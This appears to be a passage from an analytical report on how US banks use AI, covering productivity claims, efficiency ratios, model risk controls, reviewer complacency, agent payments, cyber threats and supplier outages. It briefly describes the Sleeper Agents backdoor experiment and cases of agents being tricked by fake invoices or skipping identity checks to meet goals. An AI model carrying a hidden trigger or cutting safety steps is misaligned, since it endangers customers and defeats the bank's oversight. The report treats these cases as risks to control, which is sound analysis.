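A bank may spend what it saves with AI on something else. In December 2025, an analyst asked Moynihan whether AI would reduce Bank of America's total expenses over three to five years. He replied that it would "absolutely allow us to reduce the expense base of a particular product", but that what the bank did with the money would depend on competition and on what else needed investment (transcript of *Goldman Sachs US Financial Services Conference*, 2025). AI can therefore lower the cost of opening an account while the bank's total costs rise every year.

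### A tenfold gain in engineering

Banks have made their boldest claims about programming. In January executives at Citizens told analysts that AI could make an engineer five to ten times as productive, according to AlphaStreet's *Citizens Financial Group, Inc (CFG) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The AI would write the first draft of the code and run the first tests, and engineers would check and finish the work. By July the bank expected a tenfold improvement "based on early pilot", according to a slide in Citizens Financial Group's *2Q26 Financial Results* (2026), which adds that the bank is giving the tools to its engineering teams during 2026. The tenfold figure is therefore a forecast from a small trial, and the slide doesn't define productivity, which might mean lines of code, finished features or time per task.

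The definition matters because engineers spend much of their day on things other than writing code. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of the job by a factor of *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*].

The gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.6 times as much work done. For a tenfold gain overall, AI would have to do 90% of the job instantly, including much of the testing, the meetings and the discussions about what to build.

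JPMorgan claimed a much smaller gain: its chief information officer, Lori Beer, told Reuters in March 2025 that a coding assistant had made the bank's engineers 10% to 20% more productive. Coding tools improved a lot over the following year, so the two claims don't contradict each other. But JPMorgan's figure came from tens of thousands of engineers doing their ordinary work, and pilots usually show larger gains because banks pick suitable tasks and keen people for them.

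Citizens has a more concrete result than the pilot. According to American Banker, it had its mortgage system, which has millions of lines of code, rewritten and moved to the cloud in six weeks. Ruttledge thinks generative AI is particularly good at converting code. The reason is that the old program already defines the right answer, so engineers can run both versions on the same loans and look for differences, which they can't do when building something new. The six weeks is calendar time, and doesn't include how many people worked on the project or what the bank paid the outside firms it uses for such conversions. Still, a job of that size could easily have taken a bank more than a year by hand, so the gain would remain even if accounting for these reduced it considerably.

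Citizens' savings target suggests that the bank doesn't plan to turn a tenfold gain in developer productivity into job cuts. American Banker reported that 800 people, about half of the bank's developers, had an AI coding agent, which implies around 1,600 developers. If each became ten times as productive and the bank wanted no more software than before, it would need only 160. At an assumed $175,000 a year each, cutting the other 1,440 would save about $250 million, which is most of the expense savings that Citizens hopes for across the whole bank. Either the executives expect a much smaller gain, or they plan to use most of it to produce more software.

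### Efficiency ratio and operating leverage

Investors mostly judge a bank's costs by two measures.

Efficiency ratio = noninterest expense ÷ total revenue

Operating leverage = revenue growth − expense growth

A bank's efficiency ratio is its noninterest expense divided by its revenue. Noninterest expense covers salaries, software, buildings and outside services, but not the interest a bank pays depositors or its losses on bad loans. Revenue usually includes both net interest income and fees, as it does in the quarterly filing of Citizens Financial Group (2026). A bank with a ratio of 60% spends 60 cents to bring in a dollar, so a lower ratio is better. Operating leverage is revenue growth minus expense growth, in percentage points, and when it is positive the efficiency ratio falls.

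Operating leverage and the efficiency ratio both include revenue, so either can improve without any saving. In the second quarter of 2026, Citizens' revenue rose 12.1% from a year earlier to $2,283 million, while its expenses rose 5.7%, or $75 million, to $1,394 million. Its operating leverage was therefore about 6.4 points, and its efficiency ratio improved from 64.8% to 61.1%. Net interest income accounted for almost four-fifths of the extra revenue.

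Citizens Financial Group (2026) attributed most of the rise in expenses to hiring for its private bank and to pay linked to higher fees. The savings programme also added some costs. Full-time staff rose from 17,677 to 17,727, while loans and deposits each grew by 6%. AI may have helped the bank handle more business with almost the same staff, but a bank can also lend more without AI by making larger loans.

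Other things also affect the ratio. Moynihan told investors in December that the way Bank of America accounted for certain tax credits had made its ratio about two points worse than its rivals'. When the accounting changed, the ratio improved by that much with no change in how employees worked. He expected the ratio to fall below 60%, mainly because net interest income was rising again.

### Citizens' $450 million

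Citizens calls its programme Reimagine the Bank. When the bank announced it in July 2025, chief executive Bruce Van Saun described it as a redesign of the bank that would use generative AI and agents, according to National Mortgage News' *Citizens announces AI-driven 'reimagining' of the bank*. In January 2026 the bank set a target of about $450 million in yearly pre-tax benefits by the end of 2028. This is a run-rate, the yearly pace the bank hopes to reach by then, so the 2028 accounts would include only part of it.

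About two-thirds of the target, or $300 million, is lower expenses. The rest is extra revenue, which Van Saun expects because better service should persuade customers to stay and to use more of the bank's products. For 2025, Citizens Financial Group reported expenses of $5,311 million and revenue of $8,247 million. If the whole programme had already been in place and nothing else had changed, the efficiency ratio would have been

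(5,311 − 300) ÷ (8,247 + 150) = 59.7%,

compared with the actual 64.4%. An improvement of 4.7 points would be large for a bank. It would also raise pre-tax profit by $450 million a year, provided that the bank didn't spend the money elsewhere.

Van Saun told analysts that he expected a high share of the benefits to reach profits but wasn't ready to promise it, since the bank might prefer to keep investing in its private bank. He also told American Banker that the programme was "not really about expense efficiencies", although it would produce them, and that its main aim was to serve customers better. Lower expenses make up two-thirds of his target, however, so he may be trying to reassure his staff or keep his options open.

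It is unclear how much of the $450 million would come from AI. The PYMNTS headline *Citizens Bank Mobilizes AI to Target $450 Million Operational Savings by 2028* ties the whole sum to AI and calls it savings, although a third is revenue. Van Saun made the more modest claim that roughly 60% of about 50 initiatives use some form of advanced technology such as AI, as reported in American Banker's *Citizens lays out tech overhaul, says profit goals are close*. The 60% is a share of projects, not dollars, and "advanced technology" may include things other than AI. The programme also covers new terms with suppliers and a plan for the bank's property, which could save a lot of money without any AI. If the 60% did apply to the dollars, the AI part would be worth $270 million and would lower the ratio by 2.9 points.

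The end of losses on old interest-rate contracts, called swaps, is worth as much to Citizens as the whole programme. The swaps lost money when rates rose, so the bank ended them early and has been spreading the losses over several years. The losses reduced its net interest income by $457 million in 2025, and the bank expects them to reduce it by only $3 million in 2028. That change alone would make its yearly income $454 million higher by 2028. The table applies each change to the 2025 accounts.

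| | Expenses ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as reported | 5,311 | 8,247 | 64.4% |
| With 60% of the programme's benefits | 5,131 | 8,337 | 61.5% |
| With the whole programme | 5,011 | 8,397 | 59.7% |
| With the swap losses gone, no programme | 5,311 | 8,701 | 61.0% |
| With the whole programme and the swap losses gone | 5,011 | 8,851 | 56.6% |

When an analyst asked how the ratio would fall from 62% in the last quarter of 2025 to the mid-50s, Van Saun said the first few points would come from the swaps and from replacing old fixed-rate loans and investments with ones that pay more. The programme would account for the rest. If Citizens reaches 57% in 2028, most of the improvement will therefore have come from sources other than AI.

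The timetable is another reason for caution, because more than half of the benefit is due in the final year and the costs come sooner. In July, Citizens was aiming for benefits at an annual run-rate of about $100 million by the end of 2026, $200 million by the end of 2027 and $450 million by the end of 2028. It plans to spend $50 million implementing the programme in 2026 and $100 million in each of the next two years. It expected about $45 million of benefits in 2026, which would roughly cover that year's spending.

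One of the bank's larger hopes is that software will answer about half of all calls to its call centre in the medium term. The executives based this on what they had seen at smaller firms. It would probably save less than half of the staff's time, because software takes the easy calls first. If the easy half take four minutes each and the hard half take ten, handing over the easy ones removes only 29% of the work. The remaining employees would spend all day on hard calls, which may make the job harder to fill.

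### Jobs and operating leverage at larger banks

Moynihan said in December that Erica, Bank of America's customer assistant, did the work of about 11,000 full-time employees, but he immediately added that the number might be too high, because customers may check something with Erica three times a day that they would otherwise have checked once or not at all. Twenty million customers were using it about 200 million times a quarter, so the 11,000 figure is right only if each use replaces about a minute and a half of an employee's time. If only one use in three replaces any, the figure drops below 4,000. Erica was also developed on older technology, so the biggest labour saving that the bank claims for AI owes little to the labs that issued the September warnings.

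The bank got quicker results from a similar tool for its own staff. Employees with computer problems used to talk or type to a person, but Moynihan said that within 60 days software was answering half of their questions. He saw more room for savings in departments that earlier technology had hardly changed, such as audit, finance and risk, which together employ more than 14,000 people. In 2025 the bank said it was spending about $13 billion a year on technology, including $4 billion for new projects, of which AI was only one part.

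In April 2026 Moynihan credited technology with removing 1,000 jobs through attrition, four months after telling employees that they didn't have to worry about AI replacing them. Small (2026) treated this as a broken promise in *Bank of America's CEO Told Employees 'You Don't Have to Worry'*. It wasn't quite one, since nobody lost a job they already had, though there were fewer openings for applicants. The reduction was also small, at about 0.5% of the bank's 210,000 employees. If 8% of them leave in an ordinary year, the bank only had to leave one vacancy in seventeen unfilled.

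Small reported that six of the largest US banks, including Bank of America, had together shed 15,000 employees, about 1.5% of their roughly one million staff, and that all of them gave AI some of the credit. AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes. In January 2024 Citi announced a plan to cut 20,000 jobs as part of a reorganisation that had little to do with AI, and Wells Fargo had been shrinking since 2020. A chief executive who was going to cut jobs anyway has a reason to credit AI, because investors prefer a modern bank to a struggling one. But Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, said in December that most bank chiefs were "afraid to say" that AI would leave them with fewer employees. Both pressures are real, and it is hard to know which is stronger.

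Larridin's *PNC Financial Services AI Adoption Tracker* (2026), citing PYMNTS, reports that PNC gained 30 points of operating leverage from automation between 2022 and 2025 and expects another 40 by 2030. Larridin sells AI management software, so it has an interest in making AI look successful. Taken literally, 30 points would mean that revenue had grown 30 percentage points faster than expenses. PNC's total revenue rose by only about a tenth in those years, and its expenses didn't fall by a fifth, so the figure can't describe the whole bank. It seems to refer to retail operations and customer care centres, where the bank may be comparing the volume of work with its cost. That would still be an impressive gain, but in a much smaller part of the bank.

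PNC has also identified 171 opportunities for AI, covering $1.4 billion of what it calls "addressable spend". The term usually means existing costs that a project might reduce, though Larridin lists the figure as an investment pipeline. If AI cut those costs by a fifth, PNC would save $280 million a year. The bank planned to raise its AI spending by 20% in 2026, twice as fast as its total technology spending.

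### How far to believe the figures

All these figures come from banks describing their own success, mostly to investors. A bank can report them honestly and still see little change in its profits if it doesn't cut its budget to reflect the time saved.

Imperfect drafts matter most when a bank plans to remove people from the work altogether. If a model's drafts are on average 80% as good as they should be, they help an analyst who knows how to finish them. But a bank that has stopped replacing such analysts when they leave may have nobody left who can finish the drafts.

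The banks' results suggest that modest savings are believable but the largest claims are doubtful. The case is strongest for work that a bank can check cheaply, such as converting old code or answering routine questions about passwords. Banks could settle much of the argument by publishing what it costs them to handle a call, open an account or process a mortgage before and after introducing AI, including the cost of checking and software. The efficiency ratio isn't enough, because interest rates and old swaps affect it too much.

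Large savings should eventually mean fewer jobs, since salaries are most banks' biggest expense. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said on September 29 that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare for one (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). Barr was talking about the whole economy, where 15,000 jobs at six banks would be too few to notice among roughly 160 million. Attrition also hides the effect for a while, because a bank that leaves a post empty dismisses nobody, and the person it would have hired may find work elsewhere.

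## How banks control the AI they use

An AI tool saves a bank money only if its mistakes cost less than the time it frees. Banks try to limit the number and cost of mistakes through model risk management, the procedures they use to test, approve and monitor models. Moynihan and Wiedman probably had these procedures in mind when they said publicly in September that their banks were working to control the risks.

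In the earlier call centre example, 850 employees each take about 40 calls a day, or 34,000 in all. A manager proposes an assistant that drafts replies as well as summaries. The employee can read a reply out, change it or ignore it.

### From proposal to daily use

The manager starts by entering the assistant in the bank's inventory of models. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) goes through it point by point. A bank may record what the system is for, who is responsible for it, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when the bank would suspend it. If a supplier announces a flaw in a model, the bank can look up everywhere it uses that model.

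Next the bank rates the risk. It considers how much harm a mistake could do, whether the bank could reverse it, how sensitive the data is and how much the system does by itself. The model's sophistication matters less. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). The call-centre assistant would probably get a medium rating, because an employee sees every draft but a wrong one could still cost a customer money. If the bank later let the assistant refund fees, it would have to redo the rating.

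The bank then decides what the assistant may read. The assistant needs the policy library and the caller's own account, but no other customer's. The bank also has to remove old policies, or the model may quote last year's fee. It reviews the supplier too, asking whether it stores the text of calls or trains on it, how soon it would report a security breach, and how much notice it gives before changing the model. FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026), which PNC helped to sponsor, reports that speakers at a November 2025 symposium also stressed privacy safeguards and knowing where data comes from, especially with outside vendors' models.

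People who had no part in building or buying the assistant now test it. They replay old calls and compare the drafts with the right answers. They also play difficult callers, who give false details or try to get another customer's balance. If the testers find no serious error in *n* calls, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

3 ÷ *n*.

If 3,000 test calls contain no serious errors, the testers can rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 34 serious errors a day at this call centre. To lower the limit to one a day, the testers would need about 102,000 calls without a serious error. People can't grade that many, so the bank would probably have software grade most of them and check a sample of its grades. The result holds only while real calls resemble the test calls and the supplier doesn't change the model.

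The bank also limits what the assistant can do. An instruction never to promise a refund is a weak limit, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions and a caller may persuade the model to break them. If the assistant has no access to the refund system, it can't pay a refund however it behaves. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) points out that an agent can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. An unexpected step towards that goal may create a weakness that nobody notices at the time, and the problem can grow as the agent continues. For instance, an agent told to shorten waiting times might skip an identity check.

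Banks distinguish between a human "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone acts on it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act and can step in. The call-centre assistant has a human in the loop. Watching is cheaper than approving, but it mainly suits actions the bank can undo.

Once the assistant is in use, the bank tracks how often employees change its drafts, how often customers complain, and what checkers find in a sample of calls. A jump in edits after a model update may be the earliest sign of trouble. A drop in edits is harder to interpret because the drafts may have improved or the employees may have stopped reading them.

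Finally, the bank needs a way to switch the assistant off and carry on without it. Switching off a drafting tool is easy, but carrying on is harder if the bank has already cut its staff. 850 people can handle all the calls at eight and a half minutes each, but only 85% of them at the ten minutes a call takes without the assistant. A bank that cuts as many staff as a tool allows therefore gives up part of its ability to stop using the tool. The Wolters Kluwer study found that many banks don't yet have an off switch.

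### US guidance on models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance known as SR 11-7, which shaped model risk management at American banks for fifteen years. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand a model, don't depend on its success, and have enough authority to get it changed.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 and withdrew several related documents, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

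The new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI by name, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", which covers a fraud score but not a drafted reply to a customer. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which include Bank of America, PNC and Citizens, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

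This left banks without model guidance for the systems they understood least. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, had asked the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI, though it also wanted an "innovation-centric" approach. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face the risks themselves. An opinion piece in American Banker made a similar case, citing a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard insurance policies left gaps. The increase is so large partly because there was very little generative AI in 2021. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, and in July CRA still described that request as planned.

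On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that covers everyday uses of AI such as fraud detection and customer service. A September executive order had made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI, so the term doesn't mean what it meant in Coxon's posts. The framework has sixteen components, from defining a system's purpose to internal audit. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed and approved it. The main subsidiaries of Bank of America, PNC and Citizens are national banks, so OCC examiners can use the framework when they review all three. But it creates no new requirements, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

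Regulators put pressure on banks mostly through examinations. By early summer, federal examiners were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine exams (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, six people familiar with the matter said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

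People disagree about whether bank examiners have enough power over AI. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that their existing tools would work. Examiners can act against a bank that breaks the law or runs itself unsafely, even on matters the guidance leaves out. But federal regulators had recently made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted to scrap those policies because of the growing risks from AI, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general also wanted Congress to reverse the agencies' decision to exclude AI agents from their guidance, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

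### Guidance on suppliers

Separate guidance covers third-party risk, the risk a bank takes on by depending on an outside supplier. The 2023 version applies until the agencies finalise the replacement they proposed on September 11, 2026. They took comments until November 16.

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the agencies' 2023 guidance with the proposed update, neither of which is binding. Under the 2023 guidance, the agencies expect a bank to list all its suppliers and to watch most closely those that support critical activities. The proposal drops the idea of critical activities, lets banks leave low-risk suppliers off the list, and has examiners give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment". A bank could accept a supplier that has a short history, doesn't allow site visits or can't share everything the bank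 asks for, if other factors make up for it. The bank would still be liable for what suppliers do on its behalf in regulated banking.

The agencies were thinking of financial technology firms, but the description also fits AI labs well. Labs are young companies that guard their methods, and a single bank has little power to make one disclose them. Under the proposal, the agencies would accept banks sharing the work of checking suppliers through a consortium or a standards body, which could help. Large banks could also use such a body to set common safety conditions for labs.

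### What the three banks publish

Bank of America, PNC and Citizens describe model risk management in their annual reports, but they publish too little for an outsider to judge their controls. PNC has procedures for finding and fixing problems with the soundness, accuracy and use of its models, and Citizens has validators who are independent of its model developers. Bank of America lists human oversight, transparency and accountability as principles for its use of AI.

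These are sensible commitments, but almost any large bank could publish the same ones. Error rates, or the number of AI systems a bank has rejected or switched off, would be far more informative, but the three banks don't routinely report them. Some secrecy is fair because a list of an assistant's weaknesses would help attackers, but a yearly count of serious AI incidents would reveal very little.

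### Which failures the controls catch

The controls work best on failures that happen inside the bank and often enough to show up in tests. Wrong answers are the easiest to control, because the bank knows its own policies and can compare each draft with them. The bank can guard against data leaks by restricting what a system reads, blocking outgoing messages that contain account numbers, and logging who asked for what.

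Biased lending is harder to test for. A bank can submit the same application twice with only the name or address changed. It can also compare approval rates between groups. If a model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that lenders often treat as a warning sign. The gap may come from differences in income or debt, so the bank looks for another model that predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap. In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for unintended disparities, so banks are under less outside pressure to check for them.

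US law also requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. FinRegLab reports that the lender Affirm uses generative AI to write these notices in more natural language. Any lender that does so has to check that the notices still give the true reasons.

A flaw inside a supplier's model is much harder to catch. The bank can't see the training data or the numbers that make up the model, and even the lab understands them only partly. Tests show only how the model behaves on inputs that somebody thought to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. A bank that tested the model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it on purpose, so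 the experiment doesn't show that such flaws arise naturally.

Banks therefore depend on the labs to watch for such problems, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The controls mostly don't cover harm outside the bank. Under the proposed supplier guidance, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. A relationship with a lab whose next model endangered the public wouldn't count as higher-risk unless the danger also threatened the bank.

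### When reviewers stop checking

Many of these controls depend on a person noticing a mistake, and people seem to get worse at noticing mistakes as a tool improves. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that by June, bank leaders were worried about employees who stop paying attention and miss the errors of a model that is usually right. On October 6, the New York Fed held a conference on technology and the culture of financial firms (*2026 Governance & Culture Reform Conference*, 2026). Campbell's article on flattering AI and "cognitive surrender" appeared that evening and probably describes the conference.

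Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania introduced the term cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved the results but did not remove the effect.

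Flattery adds to the problem, because reviewers are less likely to question a model that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated the flattering model as better and trusted it more, so a bank that chooses a model by staff preference may end up with the most flattering one.

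Puzzles and quarrels are very different from loan files, and the participants weren't professionals whose job is to catch errors. But professionals do only somewhat better. In a 2023 study of mammograms, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

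A bank could therefore buy a better model and end up with more errors. The number that reach customers each day is

drafts × share that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that staff miss.

The table applies this to the call centre's 34,000 daily calls, with one draft per call and assumed error rates.

| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts a day | Share that staff catch | Errors that reach customers |
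|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 680 | 90% | 68 |
| 0.5% | 170 | 90% | 17 |
| 0.5% | 170 | 50% | 85 |

The better model produces a quarter as many wrong drafts. If the bank's staff then check less carefully and catch only half of the wrong ones, more errors get through than before.

Banks can measure how closely staff check AI drafts. Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images, and a bank could similarly give staff drafts with deliberate errors, then stop any they miss from reaching customers. If employees caught too few, the bank could make them open the relevant policy before accepting a draft. The extra time would reduce what the bank saves by using AI. A second AI model could do part of the checking more cheaply, but two models from the same supplier may well make the same mistakes.

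### Agents that move money

Unlike the call-centre assistant, a customer's own agent doesn't work for the bank, so the bank can't decide how it is tested, what instructions it gets or who reviews its decisions. The bank can rely only on its fraud and identity controls, which the industry leaders in Pape's June report considered unready for agents.

A bank recognises a customer by signs such as password, device, location and typing rhythm. It treats very fast or mechanical behaviour as a sign of fraud, so a customer's AI agent may look like a criminal's program even when it has the right password. According to FinRegLab, online shops also struggle to tell good automated visitors from bad ones, and need to confirm what an agent's owner has allowed it to do.

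One solution is to give the agent its own credentials. The customer logs in at the bank and approves the agent, and the bank issues it a digital key that works only for certain accounts, up to a certain amount, until a certain date. The bank can then tell the agent from the customer and cancel the key without locking the customer out. The key doesn't help if a criminal uses a fake invoice to trick the agent into paying the wrong person, because the key is still valid and the payment looks normal. Setting a low spending limit or asking the customer to confirm each new payee would reduce the damage.

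The four large banks' October policy bars outside agents from moving money on their own, but it works only if a bank can recognise an agent. An agent that logs in with the customer's password and imitates a person at a keyboard may evade the policy.

It is also unclear who pays if an agent makes a mistake. Under US rules on electronic payments, a bank usually has to refund most of a transfer that the customer didn't authorise. But if the customer gave another person the means to use the account, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Regulators wrote the rule for people, and it is uncertain how it applies to software that misunderstood its instructions or went beyond them. A bank can avoid litigating the question by blocking agents' payments.

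## How the dangers behind the warnings could reach banks

A bank that used no AI could still lose money because of frontier models. Criminals could use them to attack it, and some of its borrowers may be building the data centres that run them. Its executives can reasonably leave the question of extinction to others. In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a 2025 paper for a European Systemic Risk Board workshop, Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, argues that governing superintelligence falls outside the main job of bodies that oversee the financial system. But Kerbl takes several nearer risks seriously, and most of them are familiar kinds of loss that AI could now cause.

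### Hacking after Mythos

US officials were worried about hacking five months before the labs' September warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an unannounced meeting in Washington on April 7 about Anthropic's Mythos model, Moneywise reported, citing Bloomberg. Moynihan attended, as did the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The officials told banks to take the model seriously and use it to find holes in their defences, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. Moynihan said in the July 16 interview, *BofA's Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks*, that Bank of America had more than 3,000 people working on cybersecurity and spent over $1 billion a year on it.

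Most banks run thousands of programs, many of them from outside companies, and some contain flaws that nobody has noticed. When somebody finds one, the supplier writes a correction, called a patch, and each bank has to test and install it. An attacker who exploits the flaw before the bank installs the patch may steal money or customer data, or shut down systems and demand a ransom. The bank then pays for refunds and repairs, and loses business while its systems are down. Frontier models help both sides, but the bank has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that it overlooked.

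The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* shows how much faster people now find software flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, about twenty times its normal rate.

All this patching is itself a danger. Suppose a bank installs 500 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. The bank then has one outage every two months. If AI raises the number of patches fivefold and rushing doubles the share that cause outages, it has five a month. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. The Bank of England expects more of this strain even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

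On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The US government counts finance, power, water and many other sectors as critical infrastructure, so the warning is only weak evidence of how often attackers hit banks.

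The timing fits a forecast the Bank of England gave in July. The Bank cited evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that users can often easily remove the open models' safeguards. Mythos appeared in April, so on that estimate open models of similar ability would arrive between August and December. By restricting Mythos, Anthropic therefore gave banks some time to prepare, but probably less than a year.

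There is good reason to think a large bank can cope. The NCSC found the new attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Tests can also make the models look more dangerous to a bank than they are. In the first half of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the newest models could complete simulated attacks on small company networks, but those networks had no active defenders, whereas a bank has a security team watching day and night. This evidence is becoming dated, however, because the models have since improved.

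A large bank can also absorb most thefts. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment instructions. It was one of the largest bank thefts on record. Bank of America's consumer business alone earned about $3 billion after tax in the second quarter of 2026, or $81 million roughly every two and a half days.

A shutdown can cost far more than a theft because banks owe each other huge sums for short periods. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted its settlement of US government bond trades. The firm temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY, the bank that handled those trades, and ICBC had to put in money. The bond market as a whole kept working, so the case shows how an attack can spread and how a rich parent can contain it.

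Small banks have less protection. They usually rent their main software from a few specialist companies, so they have fewer systems to defend but depend on how quickly those companies act. In the Bank of England's middle scenario for cyber risk, the biggest institutions strengthen their defences, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In its worst scenario, models improve rapidly, criminals get them quickly and firms adapt too slowly, so the backlog of known but unpatched flaws rises sharply. The NCSC's findings are closer to the middle scenario than to the worst.

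An attacker may be able to harm a bank without breaking into it. Kerbl considers faked recordings one of the most severe risks that existing AI poses to financial markets, because a convincing video of a bank executive admitting to hidden losses could frighten shareholders and depositors. The run on Silicon Valley Bank showed how quickly frightened depositors can endanger a bank. Kerbl recommends a traditional remedy, in which banks hold enough capital and cash to survive the first shock and a regulator that people trust is ready to respond at once.

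### When a supplier's model disappears

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of what amounts to a licensing system, although the government calls its arrangements voluntary. Customers who relied on either model lost access for 19 days, and checking Anthropic's security or finances would not have prevented that.

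The withdrawal probably did little harm to Bank of America's ordinary business. The models were still unavailable when the second quarter ended, yet the bank's leaders credited AI with productivity gains in that quarter. Erica and much of the bank's other AI don't depend on the newest models. A security team that was using Anthropic's best models to look for flaws faced a greater risk, because attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

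Without its assistant, the call centre from the earlier examples would need the equivalent of 150 more people. At $60,000 a year each, 19 days of extra work would cost

150 × $60,000 × (19 ÷ 365) = $468,000,

or about 5% of what the assistant saves in a year. That is tolerable if the bank can find the people, for instance by paying overtime. A bank that had given an agent a whole process, and no longer employed anyone who knew how to do it, would be in much more trouble.

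A bank can prepare to switch models by routing every request through its own software, so that staff keep the same tools when the model changes. JPMorgan's LLM Suite, which offers models from several labs, should make this easier. But two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way, so the bank has to adjust its instructions for the backup model and run its test calls on that model too. It has to do this again whenever either supplier releases a new version. It may also have to pay in advance for capacity at the second lab, since thousands of other companies would be trying to move there on the same day.

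A second supplier can help a great deal, provided that the two don't fail together. If a model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, the bank is without it for about 44 hours a year. With a backup that is equally reliable but fails independently, the bank would have no model for only

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours,

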